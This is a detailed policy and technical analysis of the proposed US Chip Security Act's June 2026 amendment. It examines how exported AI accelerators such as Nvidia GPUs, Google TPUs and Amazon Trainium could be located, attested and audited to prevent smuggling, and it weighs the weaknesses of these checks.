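The June amendment applies the requirement to the chip but does not name the company that must meet it. It requires Commerce to ask the public how to clarify "the categories of persons subject to this requirement". The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) assumes that exporters will have to comply, while a summary by the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) refers to "advanced chip manufacturers".

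The only kind of company that the amendment singles out for relief is one that just manufactures chips. Commerce need not apply the mechanism requirements to a company that makes a chip unless the company also designed it. TSMC would therefore not have to meet them for the TPUs, Trainiums and GPUs it makes. Intel and Samsung could have duties for chips they design and make themselves, but not for those they only make for others. The exemption would not help Broadcom, which helps design the TPU but does not manufacture it. Commerce could still demand information for its records from any of these companies, including the foundries.

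The requirements may "vary by geographical region and by party". For example, Commerce could let Google attest to the TPUs in its own Malaysian data center while requiring location verification from a Malaysian neocloud that uses Nvidia GPUs. A US-headquartered company that attests must certify, in a way Commerce can verify, that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips. It must also control their operation, repair and disposal.

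These conditions mention only US-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries, but Commerce can also accept attestations from other organizations it considers reliable. As written, the amendment doesn't make clear whether a trusted French cloud company, for example, would have to meet the same standard or could not qualify at all. Commerce would need to settle this in its regulations.

The Act would impose no requirements on chips in the United States, which would exempt much of Google's and Amazon's hardware. But if a smuggler buys accelerators from a US data center and secretly ships them abroad, nobody will have audited them or attested to them beforehand. Location software could still help if the designer installs it on every chip it sells, at home and abroad. Chips already installed abroad when the rule takes effect would seem to need a mechanism only after a reexport or a transfer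 to a new user or use.

The June amendment also does not direct Commerce to require location verification that involves physical changes to a chip. Such a requirement would force designers to redesign their products, which can take years. But this clause and the one on US chips are rules for interpreting the Act, not outright bans. The amendment preserves Commerce's other powers under export law, and Commerce would have to rely on those powers to demand a hardware change.

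On paper, the Act would also apply to foreign-designed chips. It uses the definitions of "export", "reexport" and "in-country transfer" in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US export-control statute. Those definitions cover any product subject to US controls. If the foreign direct product rule applies to one of Huawei's Ascend chips, sending it from China to Malaysia is a reexport, and the chip would need a chip security mechanism, which Huawei is unlikely to provide.

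### The waiver for foreign competition

The June amendment allows for the possibility that foreign chips without such mechanisms become serious competitors. Commerce would have to assess each year how competitive foreign accelerators are with American ones. After consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, the Secretary of Commerce could waive any of the Act's requirements by determining that:

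1. chip security mechanisms place an undue burden on US competitiveness;
2. requiring them is inconsistent with US national security interests; and
3. Commerce's powers under the Export Control Reform Act have not adequately dealt with the problems caused by a "sufficient volume" of foreign accelerators not covered by the Act's requirements.

All three conditions must hold. The Secretary must also notify three congressional committees at least 30 days in advance and give them a detailed quantitative analysis. The waiver would not need Congress's approval, and Congress could stop it only by passing a new law. The courts could do little, because the amendment places these decisions under a section of export law that exempts them from ordinary judicial review.

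The amendment does not specify what volume is "sufficient", or where the foreign chips must be. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman who opposes the Act writes that Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. A Secretary who wanted to grant a waiver might cite this growth. But sales within China show little about competition in the countries where American companies would have to use the mechanisms, including whether buyers there switch to Huawei.

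The phrase "not covered by the requirements" is also hard to apply to Huawei's Ascend chips. If they are subject to US export controls, as BIS's 2025 guidance suggests, the Act would cover many of them whenever they cross a border or change hands. Only accelerators made without the relevant US technology would clearly fall outside it. The Secretary could argue that Ascends are not covered in practice, because Huawei will not comply. The third condition would still be hard to meet, because Commerce would have to show that its existing powers, including its threats against companies that use Ascends, had not been enough.

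### Objections and replies

One objection is that checks on chips could create new vulnerabilities. Location software has to accept messages from outside, and an attacker might exploit a mistake in it. A mechanism that could disable a chip would be more dangerous, because anyone who gained control of it could shut down a data center. Cotton's 2025 bill would have required Commerce to study whether the mechanisms introduced new vulnerabilities, but it would also have required a study of ways to change how illegally acquired chips function.

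Huizenga's June amendment leaves out the study of altering smuggled chips. It also clarifies that the Act does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area), or any mechanism that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. When Commerce later considers stronger mechanisms, it would have to prioritize reducing security and confidentiality risks.

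This addresses the concern about kill switches well but the concern about location software less well, because the word "meaningfully" leaves Commerce to decide how much added risk is acceptable. An operator can avoid the software risk entirely if Commerce accepts an audit or an attestation, since neither needs new code on the chip. A national record of where every exported accelerator is would still be valuable to spies, although the amendment applies existing export law's confidentiality rules to it.

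The costs are uncertain. The Congressional Budget Office, which analyzed the March version, estimated that BIS would need ten more employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. It expected the bill's mandates on private companies to cost less than $214 million a year, the threshold at which federal law treats such costs as significant. The private-sector estimate covers only the cost of supplying information to Commerce. It excludes the cost of the mechanisms, which would be conditions of an export license, because the budget office does not count such conditions as mandates. Commerce would have to analyze that cost before proposing a rule.

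Opponents also expect US suppliers to lose sales. The former congressman in Townhall compares the Act to a 1998 law he voted for, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He fears that buyers of AI chips will likewise turn away from US suppliers if the rules become too burdensome.

The comparison shows that export rules can encourage foreign competition, but the two cases differ. Congress moved satellites into a much stricter system, whereas the Chip Security Act would add a check to products already under strict controls. His argument is also about the combined effect of three bills. One of the others, the AI Overwatch Act, would affect revenue more directly because it would ban sales of the most advanced chips to China.

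Supporters reply that better checks could increase sales. In the 2025 bill, Cotton argued that reliable mechanisms might allow larger and faster shipments to more countries. The June amendment accordingly directs Commerce to recommend where it could relax export controls for chips with these mechanisms, although Commerce need not act on its recommendations. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga says that the bill builds on existing security practices and benefited from industry feedback. The move away from mandatory location verification supports his account.

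The industry has also questioned whether the checks would work. The former congressman quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association as calling them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Eastland reports that Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require neocloud customers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of its processors for government audits. It is now hard for Nvidia to argue that tracking its own GPUs is infeasible. The objection may still have some force for other designers' chips, but only against location verification, since an audit or inventory requires no new technology.

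## How Nvidia checks where a GPU is, and what another chip would need

Location verification is one of the mechanisms the June amendment would accept, and it depends heavily on the chip's designer. Nvidia's existing Fleet Intelligence system can support it. Any other designer would have to build something similar or find a substitute for the parts it lacks.

### From optional software to a duty on neoclouds

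In December 2025 Nvidia presented Fleet Intelligence as an optional service to help data-center operators keep their GPUs running, rather than as an export-control tool. Customers would install the software themselves, and it could read data from a GPU but not change how the GPU worked. Wccftech reported that the software could indicate the country where a chip was operating. Nvidia assured customers that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. A location check can be consistent with this assurance if it runs in software that the customer installs.

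The service became generally available in May 2026, free of charge. By early November, Nvidia had begun requiring cloud providers in Southeast Asia to enroll if they wanted to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Official partners get preferred access to scarce chips.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia extended the duty to non-US neoclouds in general. Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs* quotes Nvidia's statement that the tool lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery. Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling* reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, cited Fleet Intelligence in his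 prepared testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. At the hearing, he acknowledged that smugglers are getting computers with restricted Nvidia chips into China.

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. This is a small part of what the company has sold. If all 100,000 were B200s, they would amount to about 230,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 8% of what Epoch AI estimates Nvidia shipped in the last three months of 2025 alone. Some of the GPUs may also belong to companies outside the new duty, since one of the service's early users, Lambda, is a US neocloud.

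Much about the requirement is still unknown. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date or list of covered chips and did not say what would happen to a neocloud that refused. It is also unclear whether BIS would see the data outside an audit. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* also found no enforcement procedures or penalties. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), Nvidia has not explained exactly how it will verify locations during audits.

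Customers have a reason to cooperate anyway, because they want the chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia. He called the new measures "another hurdle" that might slow business with properly vetted customers, but said his company would gladly adopt the tool if it helped those customers get approval for GPUs.

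### What Fleet Intelligence collects and verifies

Nvidia explained how the service works in a technical post, which Le Monde Informatique's *Nvidia impose la traçabilité de ses GPU IA aux néoclouds étrangers* (2026) dates to 11 May 2026. An operator installs an agent, a small program that runs in the background, on each server that contains GPUs. The agent collects telemetry, meaning regular readings of temperature, power use, errors, how busy each GPU is and the state of the links between GPUs. It sends these readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, where the operator can see its whole fleet on a dashboard.

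The agent's code is open source, so an operator can inspect it for vulnerabilities and see what it sends.

On newer GPUs, the service also performs remote attestation:

1. The agent asks the GPU for measurements of its firmware and configuration.
2. The GPU signs them with a key inside the chip. A certificate links this key to Nvidia.
3. The agent sends the signed measurements to a separate Nvidia service, which compares them with reference values that Nvidia produces whenever it builds new firmware.
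4. That service reports a pass or a fail to Fleet Intelligence.

The check runs every day and whenever the operator asks for it. A pass is good evidence that a genuine Nvidia GPU with unaltered firmware produced the reply, but it does not show where the GPU is.

Nvidia's technical post does not explain how the service determines location. The dashboard groups servers enrolled at the same physical or cloud site into "compute zones", but the post leaves open whether the customer just types in the site. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's software estimates location from telemetry and network delays, and that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software.

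Fleet Intelligence can attest only to GPUs from the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. It can monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but without attestation. This seems to be a limit of the service, not the hardware, since Hopper GPUs also contain keys. The limit matters a lot for smuggling. C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced $13.4 million worth of Nvidia hardware through Southeast Asian trade routes between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. The shipments contained A100s, H100s and GPUs based on a chip called AD102. Fleet Intelligence could monitor the H100s, though not attest to them, and does not support the other two.

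Without attestation, Nvidia has to rely on what the agent reports, and the agent runs on a server that the operator controls. A dishonest operator could alter the agent's open-source code to report GPUs that were no longer there. Attestation makes this much harder, because the operator would need a valid signature from each missing chip.

Even with a perfect attestation system, Nvidia would receive no reports from a GPU smuggled from Malaysia to Shenzhen unless someone there installed the agent and connected it. Nvidia would see only that the GPU had stopped reporting. GPUs also stop reporting when they break down, lose their network connection or are sent for repair, so someone has to investigate each case. Nvidia has not disclosed who will do this or how soon.

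### How reply times limit a chip's location

Nvidia has not published its method, but any system based on network delays relies on the fact that signals cannot travel faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number to sign and times the reply to work out the farthest away the chip could be.

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond. The message has to reach the chip and return, so it can spend at most half of the total time going one way. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, then:

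maximum distance = 200 km × *t* ÷ 2 = 100*t* km

If a GPU replies to a server in central Singapore in 5 milliseconds, it must be within about 500 km of that server. The table below gives the shortest possible reply time from several places, using approximate straight-line distances.

| Place | Distance from central Singapore | Shortest possible reply | Possible location if the reply took 5 ms? |
|---|---|---|---|
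| Johor Bahru, Malaysia | 20 km | 0.2 ms | Yes |
| Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia | 320 km | 3.2 ms | Yes |
| Jakarta, Indonesia | 900 km | 9 ms | No |
| Bangkok, Thailand | 1,430 km | 14.3 ms | No |
| Shenzhen, China | 2,600 km | 26 ms | No |

The reply rules out Shenzhen by a wide margin. It cannot show whether the GPU is in Singapore or Malaysia, and the 500 km circle also contains part of the Indonesian island of Sumatra.

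More servers can narrow the area, because the GPU must be inside every server's circle. If the same GPU replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur in 2 milliseconds, it is within 200 km of that city and therefore not in Singapore. It could still be in the nearest part of Sumatra.

Real replies take longer than these minimums because cables rarely run straight, every router adds a delay, and the chip needs time to sign the message. These delays make a chip seem farther away than it is. A GPU in Kuala Lumpur with a poor connection might take 30 milliseconds to reply to Singapore, which would not rule out Shenzhen but would not be evidence of smuggling either. The server can repeat the test many times and use the fastest reply, since one fast reply is enough to rule out a distant location.

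Published accuracy figures are scarce. Voltgrid News cites an estimate of about 20 miles (32 km) at best, from a Tech Times report on work by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. At that accuracy, a check could not reliably distinguish Johor Bahru from central Singapore, or two nearby data centers from each other.

This is often good enough for export controls. The June amendment covers chips that reach a destination of concern, and neither Singapore nor Malaysia is under a US arms embargo. Checks close to China need more precision. Taipei is about 250 km from Fuzhou, China, so a server in Taipei would need a reply in less than 2.5 milliseconds to rule Fuzhou out. That should be possible for a GPU in a well-connected Taipei data center, but perhaps not for one in the south of Taiwan, which would need a closer server.

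### What could defeat the timing check

A smuggler might leave an ordinary computer in Malaysia to answer for a GPU in Shenzhen. The computer could receive the server's message quickly, but it could not sign the reply. It would have to forward the message to Shenzhen and wait for the answer, which would add at least about 26 milliseconds. The random number prevents it from preparing a reply in advance.

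Faster connections would help the smuggler only a little. Radio signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond, about 50% faster than light in fiber. A cautious regulator could therefore set the maximum distance at 150*t* km instead of 100*t* km. A 5-millisecond reply would then mean the GPU is within 750 km of Singapore, still far from Shenzhen.

A regulator could also make the check less secure by subtracting the chip's normal signing time, say 2 milliseconds, from the total time to draw a smaller circle. An operator who found a way to sign faster could then move the chip outside that circle without detection. It is safer to subtract only the shortest time in which anyone could produce the signature, or nothing at all.

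The most serious weakness is the key. If a smuggler extracts it from the GPU, the computer in Malaysia can sign its own replies and pass every test while the GPU works in China. Tee and Happel (2026) note in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia did not design its key storage to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. They mention focused ion beams and laser scanning microscopes as tools an attacker might use. These attacks take skill and expensive machines, and if every chip has its own key, a smuggler would have to repeat the extraction for each GPU. But a government-backed buyer with thousands of chips to hide might consider the expense worthwhile.

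### Recognizing a GPU without its key

Tee and Happel propose identifying a GPU by small physical differences from manufacturing. Two H200s have the same design, but some circuits in one run slightly faster or slower than the same circuits in the other. A program sensitive to these differences gives each chip a kind of fingerprint.

Their program sets up a race between an Nvidia GPU's streaming multiprocessors, the many processing blocks that work in parallel. One thread (a single sequence of instructions) in each block reads a shared counter and adds one to it. The number each thread reads shows its place in the order, which varies from one GPU to another. The program repeats the race many times and records the results as a long list of numbers.

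If each GPU had only one fixed fingerprint, an operator could save it and send it again after moving the chip. The program therefore starts from a number called a seed, which determines which threads race and how long each waits. Someone would record each GPU's fingerprints for many seeds before sale. A server would later send the GPU one of the unused seeds and compare the resulting fingerprint with the record.

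They rented 24 H200s through the cloud marketplace vast.ai and ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, making 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds. For each GPU and seed, they treated eight runs as the registered record and used the other two as tests. They then looked for the registered fingerprint closest to each test result, adding up the differences between the two lists:

distance between fingerprints *a* and *b* = |*a*₁ − *b*₁| + |*a*₂ − *b*₂| + … + |*a*ₙ − *b*ₙ|

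| Method | Correct identifications | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One test run | 98.8% | 97.3% to 99.5% |
| Better match of two test runs | 100% | 98.5% to 100% |

These are strong results for a program that needs no special equipment or help from Nvidia. In a separate test with 8 GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds also produced clearly different fingerprints, as the method requires.

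Twenty-four GPUs is a small sample, however, and in a larger one some chips are likely to resemble each other more closely. If 1.2% of single runs failed in a fleet of 100,000 GPUs, each round of checks would also produce about 1,200 false alarms to investigate. Tee and Happel suggest collecting more fingerprints per chip to keep accuracy high, but registering enough seeds for daily checks over five years, with eight runs per seed, would occupy a GPU for almost 12 hours. Registering enough for monthly checks would take only about 23 minutes.

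The test was also easier than real verification because every GPU was already in the register and the program only had to pick the closest match. A regulator would also have to recognize a GPU that was not in the register, such as a decoy that a smuggler had bought. The experiment gives no error rate for this. It also did not establish whether fingerprints stay the same after a GPU has been moved, restarted or heated up, which Tee and Happel list as open problems.

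Timing is an even bigger difficulty. The reply takes 2.9 seconds to compute, and telling Singapore from Shenzhen requires detecting a difference of about 26 milliseconds, less than 1% of the running time. If the program's speed varied by more than this, or an operator overclocked the GPU to run it 1% faster, that would hide the extra travel time. Tee and Happel recognize this danger, but their experiment tested identification, not location. A much shorter program would help if it still produced a reliable fingerprint.

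Tee and Happel tested only H200s. Their method relies on the way Nvidia's GPUs run many threads that compete for the same memory, so it may not work on a TPU or an Ascend. Other accelerators probably have small manufacturing differences too, but researchers would have to find a way to measure them. Tee and Happel improved their program by trial and error on rented chips, without knowing exactly how the GPU works inside. In principle, others could do the same for any accelerator they can rent and program at a low enough level.

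### Requirements for another accelerator

A location check on any other accelerator would need the following parts. Some are generic, and others have to come from the chip's designer.

| Part | What Nvidia has | Who could provide it for another chip |
|---|---|---|
| Key tied to the device | A key in the GPU, with a certificate that leads back to Nvidia | Only the designer, before the chip leaves the factory |
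| Signed firmware | Firmware that can measure itself and answer requests | Only the designer |
| Agent with access to the chip | Open-source software on the server | Anyone, if the designer supplies a working interface |
| Service that checks replies | A cloud service and a set of reference values | Anyone can run it, but the designer must supply the reference values |
| Reference servers at known places | Not disclosed | Anyone with suitable machines and good network connections |
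| Someone answerable for failures | Not fully disclosed | A law, license or contract must name them |

The key is the hardest part to add later, even for the designer. If an accelerator has no key of its own, a key elsewhere in the server might help, such as one in an add-on processor or in the security hardware that Google and Amazon build into their machines. But this key would identify only the server, and an operator could remove the accelerators. To prevent this, the designer would need to make the server's key depend in some way on the installed accelerators.

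Firmware is easier if the designer is willing, because designers can often update chips already in use. The firmware needs a function that accepts a random number, signs it quickly and returns it.

An outside company could write an agent for another chip by copying the general structure of Nvidia's, which is open source. But the parts that communicate with the GPU rely on Nvidia's own software, so a TPU agent would need equivalent software from Google. Installing the agent also requires access to the server itself, which a customer who rents a virtual machine may not have. For a custom chip in its designer's own data center, the designer would therefore have to install the agent or let an auditor do it.

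The chip's designer does not have to own the service that checks replies. An auditor can verify a signature with only the public half of the chip's key, which cannot be used to forge a reply. Google or Amazon could give an auditor the public keys of its chips and the expected firmware values without revealing any secrets. This would partly solve the problem of a company checking itself, but the auditor would still need assurance that the list of keys was complete. A company could hide 10,000 chips by leaving them off the list. Comparing the list with the number of chips that the foundry and packaging companies delivered would make this much harder.

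Reference servers are the easiest part, since the same ones could test GPUs, TPUs and Ascends. They need accurate clocks and must be close enough to the data centers. The operator being checked should not control them, because it could then falsify the times. Google's cloud provided the servers for the H100 demonstration, but it would be a poor choice for checking Google's own TPUs.

Somebody must also act when a chip stops replying. For a GPU in a foreign neocloud, the operator can look for the chip and explain why it stopped, Nvidia can withhold future shipments and BIS can investigate. Nvidia has not disclosed how these responsibilities will work, but it is at least a separate company from the operator and sells chips the operator wants. When Google runs a TPU in its own data center, no supplier can refuse to sell it the next one. A regulator would have to name a responsible person at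 the company, set a deadline for explaining missing replies and decide when to send an inspector.

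## Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and other chips designed by cloud companies

When Google runs a TPU in its own Malaysian data center, it is the chip's designer, operator and cloud provider, and often its exporter. Diversion is harder because no reseller or shell company handles the chip, so a smuggler would have to steal it from Google or get help inside the company. But an official checking whether the chip is still in Malaysia has to rely on evidence that Google supplies.

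Google and Amazon already have systems for identifying the machines in their data centers. They built these systems mainly to protect customers' data from hackers and dishonest employees, so the systems are good at detecting a server with altered software. Showing that every accelerator is still present is a different task, and it is much easier if each accelerator has its own cryptographic identity than if only its server has one.

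### How Google checks its TPU servers

A root of trust is a small, protected component that a machine relies on to check its other parts. Google designed one called Titan for its servers. Cadence, a chip-design software company, described Titan's life cycle in an account of a Google talk. At the factory, each chip receives a serial number and generates its own secret key, and its identity goes into a secure database elsewhere. The chip then moves through six states by blowing one-time fuses, so it cannot return to an earlier state. None of its features work in the first state, which makes a stolen wafer of Titan chips much less useful.

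A server often contains several roots of trust, for example one for the main processor and another for a network card. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* explains how Google checked them as of May 2024:

1. When staff assemble or repair a machine, Google's management software records which roots of trust it should contain. The record includes each one's unique hardware identity, its expected firmware and its position in the machine.
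2. The software turns this record into a signed "policy" and stores it on the machine.
3. Before a machine receives any work, the system that assigns jobs asks every root of trust for freshly signed measurements.
4. If the answers match the policy, the machine receives the credentials it needs for the job. If they don't, Google gives it no customer work, and a repair system tries to reinstall its software.

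The attestation in Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence shows that a GPU is genuine. Google's check is in one way closer to an inventory, because its policy specifies which individual parts belong in each machine. Even a genuine replacement fails the check until Google updates the policy. However, the policy records a part's position within the machine but not the machine's location. Failed checks are also weak evidence of theft, since Google Cloud attributes most of them to bugs in software updates.

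It is less clear whether the TPU can sign its own replies to checks. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google*, last updated in September 2024, includes TPUs among the chips whose firmware Caliptra helps protect. Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that designers build into the chip itself. It has a unique identity and a protected signing key, so a TPU that contained it could sign its own replies. If a thief replaced that TPU with a dummy, the dummy would lack the key and the next check would fail. But Google Cloud describes Caliptra's role only in general terms and does not specify which TPU generations contain it.

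Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a service that lets phones send private data to Google's Gemini models. According to the paper, Google extended Titanium, its hardware security design, to TPUs starting with the sixth generation, Trillium. The service's TPU servers run only attested software, and nobody can open a command line on them. Their attestation relies on Titan and on keys that Google ties to it at the factory.

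This is good evidence that a TPU server is genuine and runs approved software, but it does not show that each TPU inside signs with its own key. Google's recent TPUs may well have the parts needed for chip-by-chip attestation, but only attestation of the server is clearly established.

Google also checks the attestation results itself, against its own reference values. It publishes digital fingerprints of the service's programs in a ledger. It plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence, and an export auditor would need similar access.

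### What Amazon's Nitro system attests on Trainium servers

Amazon Web Services (AWS) builds its servers around a set of components called Nitro. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) describes three of them. Separate cards handle storage and networking, a minimal hypervisor divides the server into virtual machines for customers, and the Nitro Security Chip serves as the root of trust and protects the firmware from unauthorized changes. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, Amazon's Annapurna Labs makes both the Nitro hardware and Trainium, so Amazon could connect the two more closely without another company's permission.

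In September 2025, AWS introduced a service that lets customers verify the software on the virtual machines they rent, including machines with AI chips (AWS, 2025). The supported machine types listed in AWS's *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances* include Trn2 and Trn2u, which contain Trainium2 chips, but not Trn3, which contains the newer Trainium3.

A customer who asks for proof receives a signed document. According to AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document*, the document contains an identifier for the Nitro hypervisor module that issued it, the time, measurements of the software that started the machine, and certificates for checking the signature. It can also contain a random number from the person checking it, a public key and up to 1,024 bytes of the user's own data. It has no field for an accelerator or a location.

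AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* explains that the measurements cover things such as the program that starts the operating system and the rules about which software may run. Two of the measurements, for the earliest firmware, always have the same value so that Amazon can update that code freely. A valid attestation document from a Trn2 machine therefore shows that the customer's chosen software is running on an Amazon host, but not which Trainium2 chips are in the host or how many.

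The field for user data could provide a workaround. An auditor could write a small program that counts the accelerators in a server and reads their serial numbers, if Trainium makes these available to software. Amazon would have to run the program on every Trainium server at a site, when no customer was using that server, and the program would put its list into the signed document. Because the document also contains measurements of the software, the auditor could tell that nobody had altered the program. A full Trn2 machine has 16 Trainium2 chips, which leaves 64 bytes of the field for each chip, more than enough for a serial number.

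This would catch a missing chip or a dishonest local manager. It would be less effective if Amazon itself were dishonest, because the program gets information about the hardware only through Nitro, which Amazon controls.

| | TPU server at Google | Trainium2 server at Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Root of trust | Titan, with Caliptra for at least some chips | Nitro Security Chip |
| What the attestation identifies | Particular parts of a server and their firmware | A Nitro host and the software on a rented virtual machine |
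| Is the accelerator itself attested? | Possibly on recent generations, but only the server is clearly established | No, only the host |
| Who checks the result | Google's own services | The customer |
| Does it show location? | No | No |

Commerce should ask the same questions about Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA accelerators before relying on either company's attestations. It should find out whether each accelerator has its own key and whether anyone outside the company can check a signature. Microsoft and Google both supported the Caliptra standard, but when the first specification came out, executives from both companies did not say whether or when they would use it in their clouds, according to Dark Reading's *Hardware Makers Standardize Server Chip Security With Caliptra*. Google has since described Caliptra as part of Titanium, but Microsoft's support for the standard is not evidence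 that Maia contains it.

### Operator attestation at a TPU site abroad

Under the June 2026 amendment to the Chip Security Act, which was not yet law in early December, a company such as Google could periodically confirm that it can account for all of its chips. The amendment leaves the practical details to the Commerce Department. They are easiest to work out for a particular site, such as a hypothetical large Google TPU data center in Malaysia.

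Google would need to count more than the TPUs that are running. Spare chips, chips on repair benches and chips waiting for disposal don't answer electronic checks, and a thief would probably find them easier to take. The number that should be on site is:

expected chips = chips at the last count + deliveries − chips sent elsewhere − chips destroyed

Suppose Google's last count was 18,800 TPUs. Since then it has received 400, sent 250 to a repair center in another country and destroyed 130, so it should have 18,820. If 18,350 respond through their servers and staff find another 462 in storerooms and workshops, the total is 18,812, and eight are missing. If they are TPU v7s, they equal about 18 H100-equivalents. That is too few to train a leading model, but Google would still have to find out what happened, because losing eight chips a month from many sites would add up.

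The electronic part of the count could be frequent, since Google already checks its servers before giving them work. A monthly count would match the monthly export reports that the November 2026 rule requires for shipments to US-owned sites. Staff could count the storerooms every three months. Under the amendment from the House Rules Committee, if Commerce requires companies to report failed checks, it must give them a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism before they report. A week might be enough for a server with a software fault, but Google should report a chip missing from a storeroom much sooner.

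The count also needs records that Google did not write. Google creates the policy for each machine, so it could hide a server by deleting its policy, and electronic checks would then skip that server. Broadcom's records are the best source, because Broadcom knows how many finished TPUs it delivered to Google. An auditor could compare those deliveries with the export reports, Malaysian customs records and Google's inventory. This would also reveal chips that disappeared before they reached the site, which a count inside the building would miss.

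#### Repair and disposal

Repair is harder to cover than normal operation. Under the amendment, a US company that makes an attestation must keep secure control of repair "to the extent" that it or a subsidiary carries out the work or directly supervises it. This could mean that Google must control only the repairs it carries out or supervises, which would leave a chip at an outside workshop uncovered. It could also mean that Google can't attest to a chip at all once somebody else repairs it without supervision. The second reading would protect better against diversion, but it could disqualify a company that routinely returns faulty boards to a supplier. Commerce should specify in its rule which reading applies.

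Repairs also give a thief an excuse to remove a chip. Google Cloud's Titanium document notes that rogue employees and contractors can have a legitimate reason to handle hardware. A technician could report a working TPU as faulty, install a spare and take the original. Google's management software would update the machine's policy with the new part, and the server would pass every later check. An auditor therefore needs to track each chip reported as faulty, by serial number, until it returns to service or a witness sees it destroyed.

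A permanent electronic change to a chip could provide further evidence of its disposal. Google already uses fuses to make irreversible changes to its Titan chips. If a TPU had a similar final state, Google could disable the TPU's key before destroying the chip and give the auditor a signed record. But Google would have to design this feature into the TPU.

#### What an outside auditor could test

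An auditor could pick chips from Google's records and ask to see them, then pick other chips on the data center floor and look for them in the records. The first test finds missing chips, and the second finds chips that Google left out of its records. To test the electronic system, the auditor could send random numbers to the servers and check the signed replies with Google's public keys. The auditor could also ask Google to remove a TPU without warning the people who monitor the fleet, then see whether anyone notices.

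Inspecting every installed chip by hand would be slow, but a random sample can be surprisingly informative. If a fraction *f* of the chips is missing, the chance that a sample of *n* will include at least one missing chip is approximately:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1% of the 18,820 TPUs are missing (about 188 chips), a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 20 are missing, the chance falls to about 27%. Because sampling will probably miss small thefts, the auditor would do better to look for them by counting all of the few hundred chips in the storerooms and workshops, where such thefts are easier to hide.

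### Chips in other companies' buildings

Google and Amazon are also putting their accelerators in places they don't fully control. They give up the least control through hosting, in which they still run the chips but another organization owns the site. Amazon announced such a service, AWS AI Factories, in December 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that its main intended customers are governments and regulated industries. Customers provide the building, power and network connection, while AWS installs and operates the equipment and manages it through the end of its life. Amazon plans to use Trainium3 in these facilities, according to ETCentric's *Amazon Rolls Out New AI Chips, UltraServers and AI Factories*.

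Amazon could plausibly attest to those chips, because it would still control their operation, repair and disposal. But the customer's guards would control physical access, and a government that wanted the hardware could keep Amazon's staff out. Commerce would have to decide whether this counts as "continuous and sufficiently secure control". The June amendment also requires Commerce to address how its rules apply in countries that restrict the transfer of data abroad. Customers who choose an AI Factory to keep their data under national control are likely to ask about this early.

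Amazon's Nitro attestation service may also be less useful at such sites. AWS does not support it on Outposts, which are Amazon servers in customers' buildings, or in Local Zones, its smaller sites near large cities. AI Factories are a separate product that works more like a private AWS region, so this restriction may not apply to them. Anyone planning to rely on the service there would need to confirm that it works.

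#### Trainium sales from late 2027

Amazon plans to go further and sell its chips to customers. The Indian Express' *Amazon explores selling Trainium AI chips* reports that AWS had always declined requests to buy its chips directly, but by mid-2026 was discussing sales for use outside its own data centers. On 30 November 2026, TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* reported that sales would start in late 2027 and that chief executive Andy Jassy had described the plan as a multibillion-dollar business.

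Jassy has also estimated that Amazon's chip business would take in $50 billion a year if it were a separate company selling to both AWS and outsiders. This much larger figure includes sales to AWS, so it is not a forecast of outside sales. Supply may limit outside sales at first. The Indian Express reports that current Trainium capacity sold out quickly and that demand for Trainium4 exceeded supply before its launch.

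EconoTimes' *Amazon Tests Trainium in Third-Party Data Centers Ahead of Systems Rollout* (2026) reports that Amazon is testing Trainium in facilities it does not operate and plans to sell an integrated package rather than accelerators alone. If the package includes Nitro hardware, it would help with verification because the buyer would receive a server with a root of trust. The buyer could still remove the Trainium boards and leave the server running, unless Amazon ties each board's identity to the host server.

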